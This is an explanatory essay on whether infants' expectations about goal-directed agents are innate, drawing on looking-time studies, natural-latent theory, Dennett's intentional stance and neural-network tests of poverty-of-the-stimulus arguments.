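# What machine learning of the concept "agent" shows about innateness and natural abstractions

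## What infants expect of agents, and the two questions a machine might help answer

In developmental psychology, an agent is something that acts towards goals, rather than something moved only by outside forces. A person reaching for a cup is an agent and the cup is not. Well before they can talk, human infants expect an agent to keep its goal when the objects around it change places, and to take an efficient path there. These two predictions are the infant's agent expectations. Psychologists have long argued over whether infants are born with them or learn them from experience. Some neural networks have now learned part of the same expectations from data, which is a new kind of evidence on that question. The networks also raise a separate question of whether nearly any learner would arrive at the category "agent" by studying the world, or whether machines adopt it from the people who made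 their training data.

### Two experiments and the test behind them

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a stage with two toys on it, say a ball on the left and a bear on the right. A hand reached for the ball repeatedly until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either for the ball in its new place or for the bear, which was now where the ball had been. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the bear, even though it followed the same path as before. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead of a hand, the nine-month-olds did not show this pattern.

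Three years earlier, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, argued that an infant who really attributes a goal to an agent should be able to predict how the agent will pursue it in a new situation. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the display they used, in which a small circle repeatedly jumps over an obstacle to get to a big circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. Twelve-month-olds reacted with surprise to the jump, even though they had seen it before. Infants who had watched the small circle make pointless detours from the start formed no expectation either way, so a general preference for straight lines does not explain the result.

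Both studies are violation-of-expectation tests. The experimenter repeats one event, then shows two new ones, one of which breaks a rule the infant may hold. Longer looking at the rule-breaking event counts as evidence that the infant holds the rule. But infants may also look longer at an event just because it looks new. To separate the two explanations, both studies make the rule-breaking event repeat the old movement, while the event that follows the rule looks different.

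Critics have doubted that this is enough. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old, some about inanimate objects and some about agents, and computed two differences in looking time:

- violation of expectation = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event
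- perceptual novelty = looking at the expected event − looking at the last repetition of the old event

The violation effect averaged 2.1 seconds (a standardised effect of 0.29) and the novelty effect averaged 1.7 seconds (0.24). Infants who had habituated more strongly showed a larger novelty effect but no larger violation effect, and only the violation effect shrank with age. These differences are decent evidence that the two effects are distinct, because the same factors should predict both if surprise at a broken rule were only a reaction to new sights. The evidence concerns the method as a whole, though, and not the agent studies in particular. One statistical test detected publication bias in the violation effect and another did not, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than 0.29.

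So "infants expect" means that average looking times differed by about two seconds, and many individual infants presumably show the opposite pattern. Machines can be tested in a similar way, with prediction error in place of looking time. Gandhi and colleagues built their benchmark of animated displays so that infants and models could take the same tests.

### Where the expectations might come from

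The best-known nativist answer comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) argues that children start with at least six systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each system falls between perception and belief, because it works automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, but represents abstract properties that nobody can see directly, such as an actor's intention. On her account, these systems function from birth and many other animals share them. The agent system represents actions as goal-directed, efficient, guided by perception and capable of causing change, and it treats these properties as connected. For example, three-month-olds who see a person's touch change an object then expect that person to act efficiently.

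Spelke takes only a general idea of goal-directed action to be innate, and thinks infants learn the particulars of human behaviour later. She notes that newborns attend as much to the biological motion of a hen as to that of a human, and that three-month-olds do not know that people usually reach for objects rather than places. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that she assumes core knowledge is a product of evolution and does not explain how it develops in the individual. The efficiency tests she cites also leave open whether the idea is present at birth, because the infants who passed them were three months old and had spent those months looking at people.

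According to György Gergely and Gergely Csibra's "principle of rational action", an infant relates an action, its end state and the constraints of the situation, and assumes that the agent will reach the end state by the most efficient means the situation allows. Given any two of the three, the infant can work out the third without thinking about minds. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely contrast two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road, one that cites the other side and one that cites the chicken's wish to be there. They argue that one-year-olds use only the first kind, and that children later extend it into explanations by belief and desire. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, also credits young infants with a sophisticated representation of goals. On this account, a machine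 could match the infant without representing beliefs or desires. The principle describes the form of an inference, and does not settle whether infants inherit it or learn it.

Woodward's own account is the closest of these to classical empiricism. She proposes that infants learn what other people's reaches are for by reaching themselves. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet grasp things, look equally long at both outcomes in her reaching test. Researchers gave some of them Velcro-covered "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys by batting at them. After a few minutes of this, these infants looked longer when an actor reached for the new toy.

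That is a striking result, but its interpretation has not held up well. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, ask how an infant that begins with only sensations of light, sound and movement could come to understand its own goals. They add that infants understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier. They also suspected that three-month-olds fail Woodward's test for a different reason. When a hand always reaches left for the ball, the goal could be the ball or the place on the left, and an infant with no prior expectation has no grounds to choose.

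So they removed the ambiguity. When an actor reached for the same object in two different places, three-month-olds looked longer at a later reach for a different object (13.2 seconds against 9.5). When he reached to the same place for two different objects, the infants looked longer at a reach to a different place (13.2 seconds against 7.3). They looked equally long at both outcomes after seeing the original, ambiguous evidence, and also in a control experiment where the actor looked away and let the back of his hand fall on the object. The control suggests that the infants were not just tracking contact. None of them could reach, and none needed more than 14 demonstrations.

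The older data suggest the same. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reanalysed the looking times of 650 infants too young to reach. Looking times depended most on whether the action visibly changed something and whether it gave clear evidence of its goal. Sticky mittens may work by supplying this information, as *Exploring infant action processing* (Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, 2026) also allows. First-person experience of reaching is therefore probably not necessary. This matters for the comparison with machines because a network trained only on videos also lacks that experience.

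Every infant in these experiments had spent months watching people, and researchers can't ethically deprive a child of that experience. They can withhold visual experience from animals to study simpler abilities. Spelke recounts how Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk raised rats in the dark and then put them on a platform beside an apparent drop. The rats avoided the drop on their first exposure to light, so they had not learned depth perception by seeing. A researcher who trains a neural network sets its starting state and chooses everything it sees, which is the main attraction of bringing machines into the debate.

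### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Nativists and empiricists both accept that people have innate learning machinery, and hardly anyone now defends the blank slate. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) say the two sides disagree about the "acquisition base", the unlearned psychological structures from which all concept learning starts. Empiricists think the base contains little beyond sensory and motor representations and learning mechanisms that work the same way in every domain. Nativists, whom Margolis and Laurence prefer to call "rationalists", think it also contains abstract representations, or learning mechanisms specific to a domain such as agents.

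Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* gives a simpler definition, on which nativists about a body of knowledge hold that it belongs to the individual's initial state or develops from that state without input from the environment. Showing that infants learn their expectations about agents would refute the nativist by Cain's standard, but not by Margolis and Laurence's. If infants were born with a tendency to attend to things that start moving by themselves, and with a mechanism for detecting goals in whatever they attend to, they would learn the expectations, but the nativist would still be right about the acquisition base.

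On the empiricist side, the philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a moderate position in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), with deep learning as his main evidence. He holds that the mind's innate parts are general-purpose faculties that together extract abstractions from experience. *Moderate Empiricism and Deep Learning Research* (2023) lists these faculties as perception, memory, imagination, attention and empathy. According to *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, engineers can either program abstract concepts into a system by hand or build in the general faculties and let the system find the concepts. Empathy seems an awkward item on Buckner's list when the concept to be learned is that of an agent, because empathy is a capacity for dealing with other minds, and a nativist could fairly ask what makes it general-purpose.

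In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. Woodward's reaching test illustrates this. "The hand goes for the ball" and "the hand goes left" fit the first phase of the experiment equally well, so only a learner that already favours one of them will have a definite expectation once the toys change places. Six-month-olds favour the first. Judging by Woo and colleagues' results, three-month-olds favour neither until they have seen more. An inductive bias can be innate or come from earlier learning, and it can be as general as a preference for simple rules or as specific as a disposition to look for goals. No learner can generalise without one, so a network "without built-in knowledge of agents" still has inductive biases, and these may indirectly favour agents.

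### The inference from machines

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that is useful to a wide range of learners because of how the world is structured. Natural latents are a formal version of this idea. Temperature is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, since one number summarizes the motions of countless molecules and still predicts a great deal. "Agent" might be another, because someone who knows a creature's goal can predict its route around a new obstacle without knowing anything about its muscles.

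A quick argument runs from what networks learn to both of the questions:

1. A model without built-in knowledge of agents acquires agent expectations from data.
2. Therefore (a) infants need not have these expectations innately.
3. Therefore (b) "agent" is a natural abstraction.

Someone can accept one of conclusions (a) and (b) without the other. Spelke thinks that infants have innate core knowledge of agents, and that its abstract content is useful in any habitable environment. This is close to accepting (b) while rejecting the empiricist's use of (a). Her evidence from other species would support (b) less strongly if humans, birds and fish all inherited the system from a common ancestor, because evolution may then have arrived at it only once.

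Conclusion (a) is also modest. "Need not" leaves open that infants' expectations are innate, and Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, base their nativism on seven arguments taken together. A successful model bears most directly on one kind of argument, from the poverty of the stimulus, according to which children's input is too limited for them to learn what they come to know.

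Even the modest version needs a premise that the list leaves out. For (a), that premise is comparability, meaning that neither the model's data nor its inductive biases gave it more help with agents than an infant without innate knowledge of agents would have.

For (b), the premise is that the concept is independent of us. The model must have found it in the structure of the world, not in data, labels or tests shaped by people who already had it, and learners of quite different kinds would have to find it too. A model can meet the first premise and fail the second. If it were trained on only as many cartoons as an infant might watch, the quantity of data would be modest enough, but the data would be shaped by animators who already know what an agent is, as when they make a circle jump over a wall to reach another circle.

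## What it would take for "agent" to be a natural abstraction

The world can lead learners to the concept "agent" only if it contains something for the concept to summarise. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory behind AI alignment, gives a general account of what that would be. He starts from what people use abstractions for, which is usually to summarise the information from one part of the world that matters far away. For example, where a dog is going matters to someone watching from across a park, but almost none of the detail of what each muscle is doing matters at that distance, so the watcher doesn't need to see it and couldn't anyway.

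The hypothesis is that such summaries exist in the world and are small, so that a few variables stand in for a great many. Its second part is that learners with a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same summaries, and that most human concepts are among them.

Either claim could be true without the other. The world might contain excellent summaries that most learners never find because they have no use for them. Learners might also converge for reasons that have little to do with the world. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes find convergence between models trained for similar tasks, and lists several explanations. One is that few representations can serve many tasks at once, which depends partly on the tasks. Another is that the standard method of training networks favours structurally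 simple representations. If so, two networks may share a concept because their engineers trained them the same way.

It is also unclear how far models converge. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes research at the university in which the overall geometry of concepts differed significantly between models, while local neighbourhoods stayed stable, with cars near other cars and animals near other animals. A neighbourhood of animals is narrower than the concept of agent, which must also include the small circle that jumps over a wall.

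### Natural latents

To say exactly when a summary is natural, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use probability theory. They take two or more observable variables, X₁, X₂ and so on, and a latent variable Λ, which a learner does not observe but uses to explain the observations. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- mediation = the observables are independent given Λ. For two observables, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
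- redundancy = each observable on its own fixes Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

In practice redundancy holds only approximately. The approximate version requires H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every observable Xᵢ. H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once Xᵢ is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

Temperature meets both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same temperature reading, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by studying another that is far enough away. But not every set of observations has a natural latent. Two things can depend on each other even when no variable both explains the dependence and can be determined from either one alone.

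The conditions matter because they guarantee that one observer's latent can be worked out from another's. Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with entirely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

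Bob's latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given that latent. Alice can work out her latent from either observable alone, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's guarantee has to cover that case, so X₁ must determine her latent. By the same reasoning, X₂ must determine it too, so her latent satisfies the redundancy condition.

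The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, divide the world into the same observables, and each have a latent that accounts for all of the dependence between those observables. If an infant and a network expect different reaches after two toys change places, the theorem does not apply to them.

It also doesn't guarantee that Bob has Alice's concept. If he memorises every observation, her latent is a function of his memories, but nobody would say he has her concept. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to represent natural latents as such. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a system that can pass on only a little information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that each observable determines on its own, which makes it useful to a system that must not depend on any single input. They present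 these arguments as intuitions, so their expectation still needs to be tested experimentally.

### One agent's preference over eight trials

To see how the conditions apply to goals, suppose an agent is equally likely to prefer object A or object B, and an observer watches it choose between them eight times. On each trial, it goes to its preferred object with probability 0.9, independently of the other trials. The agent's preference is the candidate natural latent.

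Mediation holds exactly. An observer who doesn't know the preference and sees the agent go to A once should expect it to go to A next time with probability 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the observer already knows that the agent prefers A, the probability should be 0.9, whatever happened on the previous trial.

For redundancy, drop any one trial and take a majority vote over the other seven. The vote is wrong only if the agent strayed from its preference on at least four of them. The probability of that is

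35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.27%. No single trial is essential, because all eight carry information about the same preference.

This is weaker than the redundancy in the theorem, however, which requires each observable *alone* to fix the latent. One trial by itself gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a similar case, 1000 rolls of a biased die, where any 999 rolls give approximately the same estimate of the bias. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, which gives much better error bounds. The eight trials can go into two groups of four in the same way:

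| Trials the observer sees | Error of a majority vote (coin toss for ties) | Uncertainty left about the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 2.8% | 0.08 bits |
| 7 | 0.27% | 0.01 bits |

With two groups of four, the preference is a fairly good approximate natural latent. The error bound is the sum of the uncertainty each group leaves about the preference, so any other latent that makes the two groups independent must leave at most about 0.16 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

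The difference between the weaker and the stricter condition matters. In the post that introduced *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say that an earlier paper of theirs used a weaker, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which gives less satisfying guarantees. They thought they had proved that the stricter kind exists wherever the weaker kind does, but then found a fatal flaw in the proof.

Nothing so far depends on where the objects are. If A stood on the left in all eight trials, the observer would face the same ambiguity as the infants in Woodward's reaching test. The latents "it prefers A" and "it prefers the left" would have the same value in every case, so if one is natural, the other is too.

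Suppose A stands on the left for the first four trials and on the right for the last four. If the agent is after A, both groups of trials point to the same preferred object but to different sides, so only the preference for an object is still redundant. If the agent is after a place instead, only the preference for a side is still redundant. Woo and colleagues gave three-month-olds this kind of evidence.

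A latent is therefore natural relative to a range of situations. If object A was always on the left in a network's training data, a prediction that the agent will go left after the objects are swapped is consistent with that data. Objects in the real world do seem to move around all the time, and animals that want food rarely seem to care which side it is on, but this is a further premise about the situations learners meet, and it may not hold in a set of training videos.

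### From one goal to the category "agent"

An observer who infers the preference has learned one fact about one creature, which the example already assumes is an agent. "Agent" is a general category whose members have very different goals.

Behaviour that reveals an agent's goal almost perfectly is much poorer evidence that something has a goal at all. If only half of the things the observer meets are agents of this sort, and the rest move to A or B at random, the observer's best guess about whether something is an agent will be wrong about 23% of the time after four trials and still about 13% of the time after eight. These errors happen because some of the random movers go to the same object repeatedly by luck, and some agents go to the object that isn't their goal.

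"Agent" also fails to mediate between the trials here, because knowing that a thing is an agent doesn't make them independent. An observer who knows only that, and sees the thing go to A four times, should still expect it to go to A again. The trials become independent only if the observer knows whether the thing has a goal and what that goal is.

So the category needs its own argument, and the best place to look for one is in which behaviours occur together. If things that take the shortest way around a wall also tend to keep the same targets when objects move, and to start moving without a push, then each behaviour is evidence for the others, and "agent" summarises what they have in common. The infants Spelke describes, who connect causing a change with acting efficiently, would be well adapted to such a world. But these behaviours don't always occur together. A wind-up toy moves by itself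 without having a goal, and a thermostat keeps to a target without moving around.

Robert Adragna, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, points out that the two conditions also don't explain why a learner would settle on one natural latent in particular. The members of a collection of dogs share information that would make "dog" a natural latent, but every subset of that collection would give a natural latent in the same way. Any dataset may therefore contain an enormous number of them. In the case of agents, "human hand", "animal" and "thing with a goal" might all qualify. A learner has a reason to prefer the widest of these if it keeps seeing unfamiliar creatures, but not if it only ever sees hands.

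### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already argued that people who see agents are seeing something real. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes it will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts it will act accordingly.

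The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do. One objection is that it works for everything, but Dennett answers that it doesn't always add predictive power. His example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, so the beliefs and desires don't improve the prediction.

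Robert Nozick, another philosopher, objected that this makes agency depend on the observer's limitations. Martians so good at physics that they could predict every particle on Wall Street would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, so to them people would be mere mechanisms. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

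He then imagines a prediction contest. Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone, and a human and a Martian both hear her ask the caller whether he is bringing the boss home to dinner and tell him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every event on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision at an intersection, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

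The stockbroker is close to an example of mediation. Once we know that he ordered 500 shares, the details of how he dialled add almost nothing to our prediction of what the market will do. Dennett's argument thus supports the claim about the world, that a small summary exists, but it gives less support to the claim about learners. The Martians can ignore the pattern without losing accuracy, and with unlimited computing power they don't need the economy it offers. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* sets out the objection that a person still seems to be a believer relative to us but not relative to the Martians. Dennett's best answer is that the Martians must already have the concept, because beings who theorise and communicate have to regard themselves as having beliefs and desires. This answer applies to Martians who talk to each other, but not to every system that makes predictions.

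In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a copy that records each item separately, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He prints several pictures of 900 dots each, and most of the pictures show black and white bars with some random noise. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer, unless the noise has hidden the bars completely. The preference in the eight trials also passes this test. Recording each choice separately takes 8 bits per run, while a code that uses the preference needs only about 4.7 on average.

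His most vivid example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a general-purpose computer out of these cells, and it could play chess. It would take up about ten trillion cells. An observer with enough time could predict every cell perfectly from the rule. Another observer, who realised that the cells were playing chess, could predict the next move by asking what a good player would do. The rule is all the physics the grid has, so the Martians could not know more of it than we do, and the second observer still does far less work than the first.

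### How much is up to the observer

Dennett accepts that more than one pattern can be real. Jones and Brown might interpret Ella in ways that mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each does much better than chance and treats his own failures as noise. On Dennett's view, there need be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. This is a problem for the hypothesis that learners converge, because two learners could settle on different patterns and do equally well. But Jones and Brown both treat Ella as an agent, so their disagreement shows that her particular beliefs and desires may be indeterminate, not that the category "agent" is.

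Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go after the category itself. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. In each case, they argue, the verdict depends on a choice that the observer could have made differently:

- For the boundary, the observer may count a stick that a person is holding as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
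- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer puts into the model.
- A goal is available for anything. A rock could have the goal of rolling down the hill, and even a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour whatever.
- A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs counts as adaptive if any change in output will do, and as non-adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

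Together these choices make up a "reference frame", and Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on which frame is used.

Mathematical work on the intentional stance points to the same conclusion. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals and beliefs as part of an optional perspective on a system, not as inherent properties of it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the observer picks a set of good states and treats the system as trying to stay within it. Anyone can test how the system physically moves from state to state, but another observer might choose a different set of good states.

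These arguments show that we have to choose a frame of reference, but not that every choice is equally good. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists don't consider it less real for that. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's position, jbkjr (2021) writes that how well the intentional stance predicts a system from a given observer's point of view is an objective fact, even though there is no observer-independent fact about whether the system is an agent. By that standard, the rock is a poor candidate because attributing a goal to it doesn't improve the prediction that it will roll downhill. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing between frames, but leave comparing it with other principles to future research.

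Dennett also thinks that observers have less freedom in how they interpret a system as it becomes more complicated. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. If it also had eyes that recognised shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, hardly any other interpretation would fit. This is a good reply for dogs and people, but it helps little with the displays that psychologists show to infants and networks. The agent in these displays is often a plain shape moving among a few objects, which leaves the most room for rival interpretations.

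Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different difficulty in a comment on jbkjr's post. The intentional stance may predict everything a system has done so far, but this alone does not explain why the stance should keep working in situations nobody has observed. Shah was thinking of the risks from advanced AI, but the point applies equally to a hand that has always gone left. jbkjr agreed that one needs further assumptions, for example about the system's internal workings or inductive biases.

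*Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum post, makes the sharpest case against convergence in general. It argues that learners share abstractions almost entirely because the learners themselves are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". A system with unlimited memory can look up the right action for every situation and needs no abstractions. Goals matter too. In the post's example, two programs can flip the squares of a 36-square grid between black and white. One earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other for a black centre with a white rim. The post predicts that the first program will acquire the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "centre" and "rim", although both see the same grid through the same sensors. If convergence requires similar senses, environments, constraints and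 goals, then "a wide variety of learners" seems like an exaggeration.

Wentworth agreed in the comments that learners need mostly the same environment to converge. He said that learners with different senses can still converge but need greater capabilities first. Humans, for example, cannot see infrared or radio waves but have developed concepts of both. He also said that a failure to converge across different constraints and goals would be among the clearest ways to falsify his hypothesis, provided that the goals reward fairly general capabilities and the learner achieves them.

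That last condition makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can attribute any failure to a lack of generality. A small network that never acquires "agent" would not count against it. Wentworth does predict that weaker learners will use a subset of a discrete set of natural abstractions, not a continuous range of intermediate ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a less ambitious view, on which abstractions converge under similar pressures, as sharks and dolphins came to look alike, but may not stay similar if those pressures change.

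Perhaps the best argument that "agent" in particular is a natural abstraction comes from another comment on *Abstractions are not Natural*. If both programs share a grid, the first has a reason to learn "centre" and "rim", because it has to predict what the second will do. Similarly, whatever an animal's goals, other animals may eat it, feed it or get to what it wants first, so a concept that predicts their behaviour is useful for a very wide range of goals. This makes "agent" a better candidate than most concepts for learners that have limited resources and share their world with others, but the argument does not extend to Martians with unlimited computing power or to a learner that lives alone.

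### Innate and natural are different properties

A concept can be innate, natural, both or neither:

| | Natural | Not natural |
|---|---|---|
| **Innate** | Edges in a visual scene | The honeybee's dance signal for flowers at a certain distance |
| **Learned** | Radio waves | The metre |

Dennett mentions that the human visual system has built-in edge detectors, and edges are useful to almost anything that navigates by sight. Honeybees dance largely by instinct, but their signal interests only other bees and the people who study them. Nobody is born with a concept of radio waves. The metre is a convention, and other cultures have measured in cubits and yards. Those cultures all share the concept of distance, which is a much better candidate for a natural abstraction.

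Evolution can build in a concept because it would be useful to nearly any creature, or only because it suited one species. In an example Dennett borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Each animal represents insects in a way that suits how it feeds, and neither needs the other's representation.

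An innate concept of agent could be general, or it could be specific to primates and tuned to hands, faces and the direction of gaze. Evidence that human infants are born with the concept would not show which kind it is. Infants might also be born with it even if many different learners can acquire it. If the signs of agency are as redundant as the hypothesis requires, the concept should be fairly easy to learn, so there would be less advantage in being born with it. But a young animal that has to learn from experience which things are hunting it may not survive long enough to use what it learns.

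## What successful learning shows about innateness

Most poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments concern grammar, but Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, count agency among the capacities to which they apply. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, break the argument about grammar into five steps. A version for agents needs only four:

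1. Infants reliably come to expect agents to keep their goals and to take efficient paths.
2. Everything infants have seen by that age also fits other generalisations, such as that a hand keeps going to the same side.
3. A learner with only general-purpose mechanisms could not reliably pick the right generalisation from that evidence.
4. Therefore infants have innate structure that favours it.

The looking-time experiments support premise 1. Premise 2 is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any finite set of observations fits many generalisations. Critics point out that people can recognise a curry they have never tasted, and nobody thinks this requires an innate system for learning about curries. Margolis and Laurence reply that the issue is whether general-purpose learning would go beyond the evidence in the right way, not whether it would go beyond it at all.

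The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, which both sides long had to judge by intuition. *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2022) calls this reliance on intuition a weakness of the argument, since it is very hard to tell what a body of evidence warrants. Neural networks seem to offer a way to check the premise. A network that learns the expectations with no built-in knowledge of agents looks like a counterexample to it.

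Whether a network's success counts against innateness depends on how much data the network needed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) separates two claims that linguists sometimes conflate. The strong claim is that no amount of data would be enough for a learner without innate knowledge of the domain. The developmental claim is that the data children actually get would not be enough. Suppose a network passed Woodward's reaching test only after a million hours of video, which is more than a century of footage. That would refute the strong claim about agents but not the developmental claim, and the argument above needs only the developmental claim.

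### The precedent in grammar

Linguists have already had this dispute over language models. Their standard example is the English yes/no question. A child who hears "the dog is hungry" and "is the dog hungry?" could conclude that speakers move the first "is" to the front, or that they move the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only for longer sentences such as "the dog that is barking is hungry", where the first rule produces "is the dog that barking is hungry?" By one count that Yang and colleagues cite, sentences that would show which rule is correct make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Yet children consistently apply the main-clause rule from about age four and a half. Noam Chomsky and his followers concluded that children are born with a "universal grammar" that rules out the simpler alternative.

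In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute this approach, because they learn to write grammatical sentences from text alone, without being given a grammar. Millière and Buckner agree that this seriously challenges the strong claim. Although Chesi works in Chomsky's tradition, his 2024 paper *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* also finds partial support for Piantadosi in the evidence on the poverty of the stimulus.

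The main reply, made by Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, is that people learn to speak from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do, and that this was the mystery Chomsky originally pointed to. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, report that children hear roughly 2 to 11 million words a year, or between tens of millions and a hundred million by puberty. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 200 billion words, some 20,000 years' worth of human listening. The language model RoBERTa also did worse with less data. When trained on 30 billion words, it came within two percentage points of human accuracy on 6 of 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, while versions trained on 100 million words did so on 2 at most.

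Researchers have since become better at training on small amounts of text. Millière and Buckner describe the BabyLM challenge, in which entrants train models on a small corpus that includes child-directed speech and children's books. The winners of the first round scored higher on a standard test of syntax than models trained on trillions of words.

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the developmental claim. They trained networks on 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, after removing every sentence that gave direct evidence for the rules being tested. They also trained on 100 million unfiltered words. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a network was correct if it assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The table compares a transformer, the kind of network behind current language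 models, with a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four words before it.

| Rule | Four-word model, 10M words | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 100M words | Age of children who know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 61% | 56% | 52% | 3 to 5 |
| Where a "who" or "what" can come from | 58% | 68% | 82% | from 3 |
| Whom "himself" or "herself" refers to | 45% | 53% | 73% | 3 to 6 |
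| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77% | 78% | 92% | 3 to 4 |

The transformer scored above chance on all four rules after training on 10 million words with no direct evidence for them. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible way to learn the rules, but that children learn most of them more efficiently than the transformer does.

For yes/no questions, even that claim seems too strong. The transformer got no better with ten times the data, and it did worse than the four-word model, which cannot represent a main clause. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (Linzen, 2018) explains how this can happen. In an earlier experiment, a network preferred the correct form of such questions, but so did a model that used only pairs of neighbouring words, because "who is" is more common in English than "who crying". The results for "himself"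 and for "who" and "what" are more convincing, because there the transformer did better than the four-word model and improved with more data.

Scale does solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the same test. In grammar, then, the strong claim is false and the developmental claim is still open. Piantadosi's opponents can accept that the strong claim is false and keep most of their position.

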